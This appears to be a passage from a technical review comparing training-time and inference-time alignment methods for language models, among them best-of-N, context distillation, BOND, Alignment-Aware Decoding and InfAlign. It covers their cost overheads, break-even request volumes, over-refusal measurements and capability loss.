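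| Rewriting | MT-Bench 4.82 with Aligner, 6.90 after DPO | 108 ms for P-Aligner; no first word until the draft is complete for Aligner | n.m. | Several turns n.m. | n.m. against adaptive attacks | Harmlessness +36.0 to −32.7 points, depending on the number of rounds | About 50,000 corrected answers for Aligner |
| Safety classifiers | Coding 5.1 points lower (Fable 5.1) | 23.7% more computing cost in the first system; waiting time n.m. | Up 0.38 points | Listed topics only | Automated attacks succeeded under 5% of the time, 86% without | n.m. | Total n.m. |

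### Which comparisons are fair

Most of the fair comparisons are within a row, where one team ran the same tests on the same model with and without training. The best is BarrierSteer against Circuit Breaker, because Tran and colleagues reported accuracy, wrongful refusals and attack results for both methods on four models. The comparison of FaRMA with PPO is also fair on reward and speed. URIAL's comparison uses the same base model on both sides, but one side gets three examples and the other a long post-training process.

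Comparing figures down a column is much riskier. AlignBeam's over-refusal rate of 22.3% isn't directly comparable to the 0.05% of live traffic that Anthropic's latest classifiers flagged, because the first figure comes from harmless requests chosen to look dangerous and the second from everything users asked. If harmless requests that look dangerous made up 0.2% of traffic, refusing 22.3% of them would add only 0.002 × 22.3% ≈ 0.045% to the overall refusal rate. So the two systems could be about equally cautious, even though one figure is hundreds of times the other.

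How a study defines a refusal can also triple the rate it reports. Chawla and colleagues tested the unmodified Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of direct harmful requests. Using phrase matching, they counted 16.9% of its answers as refusals, while a classifier judged 51.7% of the answers safe.

Speeds differ for reasons unrelated to the methods. AlignBeam ran on a single workstation graphics card, Herbster and colleagues' steering ran on four H100s, and Nudging's headline timings came from API calls without caching. The methods also achieve different levels of alignment. Mirror steering preserved accuracy best in the honesty test but restored the least honesty.

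### What published accounts leave out

The most damaging omission is accuracy measured with the safety settings on. The experiments on ARGS, FaRMA and LARA didn't test accuracy on ordinary tasks, and AlignBeam's accuracy figures come from a faster mode than its safety figures. Chawla and colleagues found that dropping the judge and using one opening left refusals of harmful requests unchanged or slightly higher, while refusals on XSTest rose by 6.4 points. That would make the faster mode, which takes about twice as long as the unmodified model, a sensible setting for measuring safety and accuracy together. However, they also put the one-opening version at only about 80% of the full safety gain.

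Few papers report throughput on a busy server. A graphics card handling one request at a time spends much of its time waiting for the model's weights to arrive from memory, so it can often do extra arithmetic with little delay. A commercial server uses that time to process other people's requests. Generating four samples in parallel might barely slow down a single user on an idle machine, but on a full one the three extra samples displace three other answers. Tests on single requests can therefore understate what a method costs a company.

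URIAL, AlignBeam and Aligner were not tested against adaptive attacks comparable to the paid ones on Anthropic's classifiers. AlignBeam's prompts were also single-turn and at most 200 tokens long, so its tests left out attackers who build up to a harmful request gradually.

Most accounts leave out the training of helper models. This is reasonable if the helper already exists and serves many purposes, but a developer who has to train one should count that training.

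### The break-even volume

Training costs a lot once, while an inference-time method costs a little on every request. If training costs F, an unmodified request costs c and the method's overhead is h, then the two cost the same after

V = F / (h · c) requests

Suppose that training costs $2 million, a request costs $0.002, and an inference-time method has 100% overhead. The method adds $0.002 to each request, so it breaks even with training at 2,000,000 / 0.002 = 1 billion requests. Training is cheaper only above that volume. With 1% overhead, the method adds $0.00002 to each request, and break-even moves to 100 billion requests. This comparison assumes that training and the method produce equally good and equally safe answers.

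The next table applies the same hypothetical prices to overheads from the earlier sections, treating extra time as extra cost.

| Overhead | Method with roughly that overhead | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Probe-based safety classifiers | 100 billion |
| 4% | Three-example prompt with caching | 25 billion |
| 15% | Nudging with caching | 6.7 billion |
| 100% | Best-of-2 | 1 billion |
| 360–560% | AlignBeam | 180–280 million |
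| 1,500% | Best-of-16 | 67 million |

The first row is only a calculation. In Anthropic's tests, safety training alone gave far less protection than the classifiers, so a developer couldn't get the same result by spending the $2 million on training.

A developer also has to reach the break-even volume before replacing the model, because a new model needs new training. Anthropic went from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 in five months. Serving a billion requests in that time means averaging about 6.5 million a day, which a popular chatbot can easily do but most specialised products cannot.

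InstructGPT's final training took 60 petaflop/s-days, or about 5.2 × 10²¹ operations. Running a model with 175 billion parameters takes about 350 billion operations per token, so a 500-token request takes 1.75 × 10¹⁴ operations. At that rate, a method with 100% overhead would add roughly as much computation as the training used after only 30 million requests. This comparison leaves out the contractors and researchers, who probably cost more than the computing, judging by Leike's estimate of the total cost.

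Capability loss changes the calculation. Let ℓ_T be the value lost per request because training made the model worse, ℓ_I the same loss from the inference-time method, and S the method's set-up cost. The totals are then equal at

V = (F − S) / (h · c + ℓ_I − ℓ_T)

Suppose that a wrong answer costs $0.05 and training makes the model wrong on one more request in 100. Then ℓ_T is $0.0005, and with the other figures as before, break-even at 100% overhead rises from 1 billion to 1.33 billion requests. If training made the model wrong on four more requests in 100, the loss would equal the overhead and training would never pay for itself. At 1% overhead, one extra wrong answer in 2,500 requests would have the same effect.

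The loss can also be negative. Tuning gave Llama-3.1-8B abilities that URIAL's prompt didn't bring out, and in such cases training breaks even much sooner.

### Distilling a prompt into the weights

A developer who has passed the break-even volume can keep the behaviour and remove the overhead by training the model to imitate how it responds under the inference-time method. The earliest version of this for alignment is in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021). The paper's prompt contained 14 invented conversations with a helpful and polite assistant. It was 4,600 words long and probably filled at least three quarters of the model's 8,192-token window.

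They called their remedy context distillation. It trains a copy of the model to make the same predictions without the prompt that the original makes with it. The copy minimises

L(θ) = KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

where C is the prompt, X is ordinary text, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the copy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it is zero when they match.

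Simply training a model on a prompt's text has a different effect from giving it the prompt. A model given the numbers 1 to 63 in a prompt predicts 64 next. Fine-tuning it on that list raises the probability it gives to text that counts upwards, but doesn't make it predict 64 at the start of its next text.

The distilled copy behaved much like the prompted model. Both produced less toxic text than the original model, but people comparing the two preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time. Askell and colleagues call this weak evidence that distillation lost something.

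Distillation makes most sense for long prompts. Caching already cuts the overhead of URIAL's shorter prompt to about 4%, or $0.00008 per request at the hypothetical prices, so a distillation run costing $20,000 would pay for itself only after 250 million requests.

Distillation also needs a prompt that stays the same across requests. *In-Context Alignment* (2023) describes a system that picks new examples for each request from a collection of 9,716 and gives them up to 3,000 tokens, leaving 1,000 for the answer. That system has no single prompt to distil, so a developer who wanted to remove the overhead would probably fine-tune on the collection instead.

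### Imitating best-of-N

Best-of-N has much more overhead to remove. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, train a model to write in one attempt the kind of answer that best-of-N would have selected. They start from a formula for how selection changes the model's probabilities. When any exact answer is unlikely to appear twice, it is approximately

probability under best-of-N ≈ N · π(y) · q(y)^(N−1)

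where π(y) is the model's own probability for answer y and q(y) is the share of the model's answers that score no higher. With best-of-4, an answer better than 90% of the others becomes 4 × 0.9³ = 2.9 times as likely. A middling answer becomes half as likely, and one that beats only 10% almost disappears.

Estimating these ranks for a large N would take many samples per training prompt. Sessa and colleagues avoid this by using best-of-2 repeatedly. Picking the better of two answers, each already the better of two, is the same as best-of-4, and five rounds amount to best-of-32. Their practical version, J-BOND, needs three samples per prompt: one from the model in training and two from a slower-moving average of its past weights. The trained model then answers with a single sample.

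On Gemma 7B, J-BOND reached a given reward while staying closer to the starting model than a standard reinforcement learning method did. Google also used it to train the released Gemma 1.1 models. According to the paper, J-BOND led to better results on academic benchmarks, but the paper's experiments report rewards and distances from the starting model, not benchmark scores.

### Alignment-Aware Decoding

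Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, begin with a model that has already had alignment training and try to get more out of that training. They use DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers while keeping the model close to its earlier version. Because of that constraint, the trained model keeps some of the earlier version's habits. Their method, AAD, runs both versions side by side:

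1. It keeps the tokens that the trained version considers at least a tenth as likely as its favourite.
2. From these, it picks the token whose probability rose by the largest factor during DPO.

Suppose that DPO lowered one token's probability from 0.60 to 0.50 and raised another's from 0.10 to 0.30. Ordinary decoding would pick the first token, but AAD picks the second because its probability tripled. A third token rose twentyfold, from 0.001 to 0.02, but AAD excludes it because 0.02 is below the cut-off of 0.05. Without the cut-off, AAD would often choose strange words whose probabilities DPO had barely learned.

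AAD had the highest average reward in all 24 combinations of four models and six datasets. Those models were trained with DPO on only a tenth of the available data, through a small add-on to the weights. After full fine-tuning, AAD led in 8 of 12 combinations, which fits the idea that it recovers what training left unused. People preferred it to ordinary decoding from the DPO model 58.7% of the time. This is a modest result, since the study had 502 judgements spread over four comparisons. AAD gave mixed results with models trained by PPO.

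On one graphics card, AAD ran at about half the speed of ordinary decoding. Two cards raised this to about three quarters, but each token then used about 2.7 times the card time of ordinary decoding (2 / 0.75), compared with about 2 times on a single card. The plain-language summary of *Alignment-Aware Decoding* describes the gains as coming "without any extra training", which is true only for a developer who has already trained a model with DPO and kept the version from before that training.

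To avoid the overhead, Berdoz and colleagues turned AAD's answers into training data. They ran DPO again, using each AAD answer as the preferred response and an ordinary sample from the DPO model as the rejected one. In their first experiment, the retrained model nearly matched a model trained on all the original data, although they had used only 10% of it. They then tried two more datasets. The table shows how often the retrained model beat the original DPO model when both used ordinary decoding.

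| Training on AAD's answers | UltraFeedback | Argilla |
|---|---|---|
| One round, starting again from the model before DPO | 57.6% | 52.1% |
| One round, continuing from the DPO model | 62.0% | 62.9% |
| Two rounds | 49.9% | 38.4% |

(The paper describes the second row's starting point in two different ways, and the table follows its main text.) One round of retraining helped, but a second undid the gain. On UltraFeedback, even the best retrained model had an average reward of −0.20 with ordinary decoding, compared with 2.21 with AAD, which means much of the benefit still depended on running two models.

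### InfAlign

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to work well with its inference-time procedure, whereas the other methods train it to do without one. Suppose one model's answers always score 6, and another's score 3 or 8 with equal probability. With one answer per request, the first model is better, averaging 6 against 5.5. With best-of-4, the second is better, because it almost always produces at least one 8 and so averages 7.7. Ordinary training would favour the first model, even for a company that uses best-of-4 and would get better answers from the second.

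For safety, the worst of four answers matters instead of the best, because an attacker who can try four times can keep the most harmful one. If the same numbers measured safety, the first model's worst answer would still score 6, while the second's would average only 3.3.

InfAlign changes the reward before training:

1. The starting model writes 100 answers to each training prompt. The reward of any new answer becomes its rank u, the share of those 100 that it beats.
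2. For best-of-4, a formula such as e^(10u) stretches the top of the scale. Moving from rank 0.9 to 1 then earns more than moving from 0.5 to 0.9. For worst-of-4, −e^(−10u) stretches the bottom, so nearly all the reward comes from avoiding the worst answers.
3. PPO trains the model on the new reward, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

On Google's PaLM-2 S, best-of-4 win rates against the starting model were up to 3% higher than those of the best rival training method for helpfulness, and up to 8% higher for summaries. Worst-of-4 win rates for harmlessness were up to 5% higher. These comparisons were scored by a larger reward model, whose judgments matched human preferences about 77% of the time.

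InfAlign doesn't save computation per request, because the company still samples four answers. It also adds the computation needed for training and for generating 100 answers per training prompt. InfAlign gets better results from the same four samples, so a company might be able to match the old quality with fewer, but Balashankar and colleagues didn't test this.

### Whether the capability loss comes back

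Training a model to imitate best-of-N can bring the loss back. The clearest evidence is the OpenLLaMA-3B experiment in Lin and colleagues' paper on weight averaging. Training on the best of several samples, a simple way to imitate best-of-N, made the model worse at translation and reading comprehension. Selecting among a frozen model's answers affects only the requests it is applied to, whereas training on the selected answers changes weights that every other task uses.

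The newer methods penalise distance from the starting model to limit forgetting. Balashankar and colleagues prove that in a simplified type of model, this penalty has the same effect as continuing to train on the original fine-tuning examples. OpenAI similarly mixed pretraining text into InstructGPT's training, which recovered some abilities much better than others. Sessa and colleagues show that imitating a larger N corresponds to a weaker penalty, so the methods that save the most computation at inference may also carry the most risk of forgetting.

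Direct measurements are scarce. Askell and colleagues found that the prompted and distilled models both scored slightly lower on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, so distillation didn't introduce the loss. Changing the test's formatting affected the score much more. With the prompt, coding scores fell for small models and rose for the two largest, which had 13 and 52 billion parameters. The AAD and InfAlign experiments measured rewards and preferences, which could miss a decline in mathematics or factual recall.

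The more overhead training removes, the more accuracy a developer can afford to lose. At the hypothetical prices, replacing best-of-16 saves $0.03 per request, so a 10-point fall in accuracy, which would cost $0.005, would leave most of the saving. Distilling a cached three-example prompt saves $0.00008 per request, which a fall of 0.16 points would cancel.
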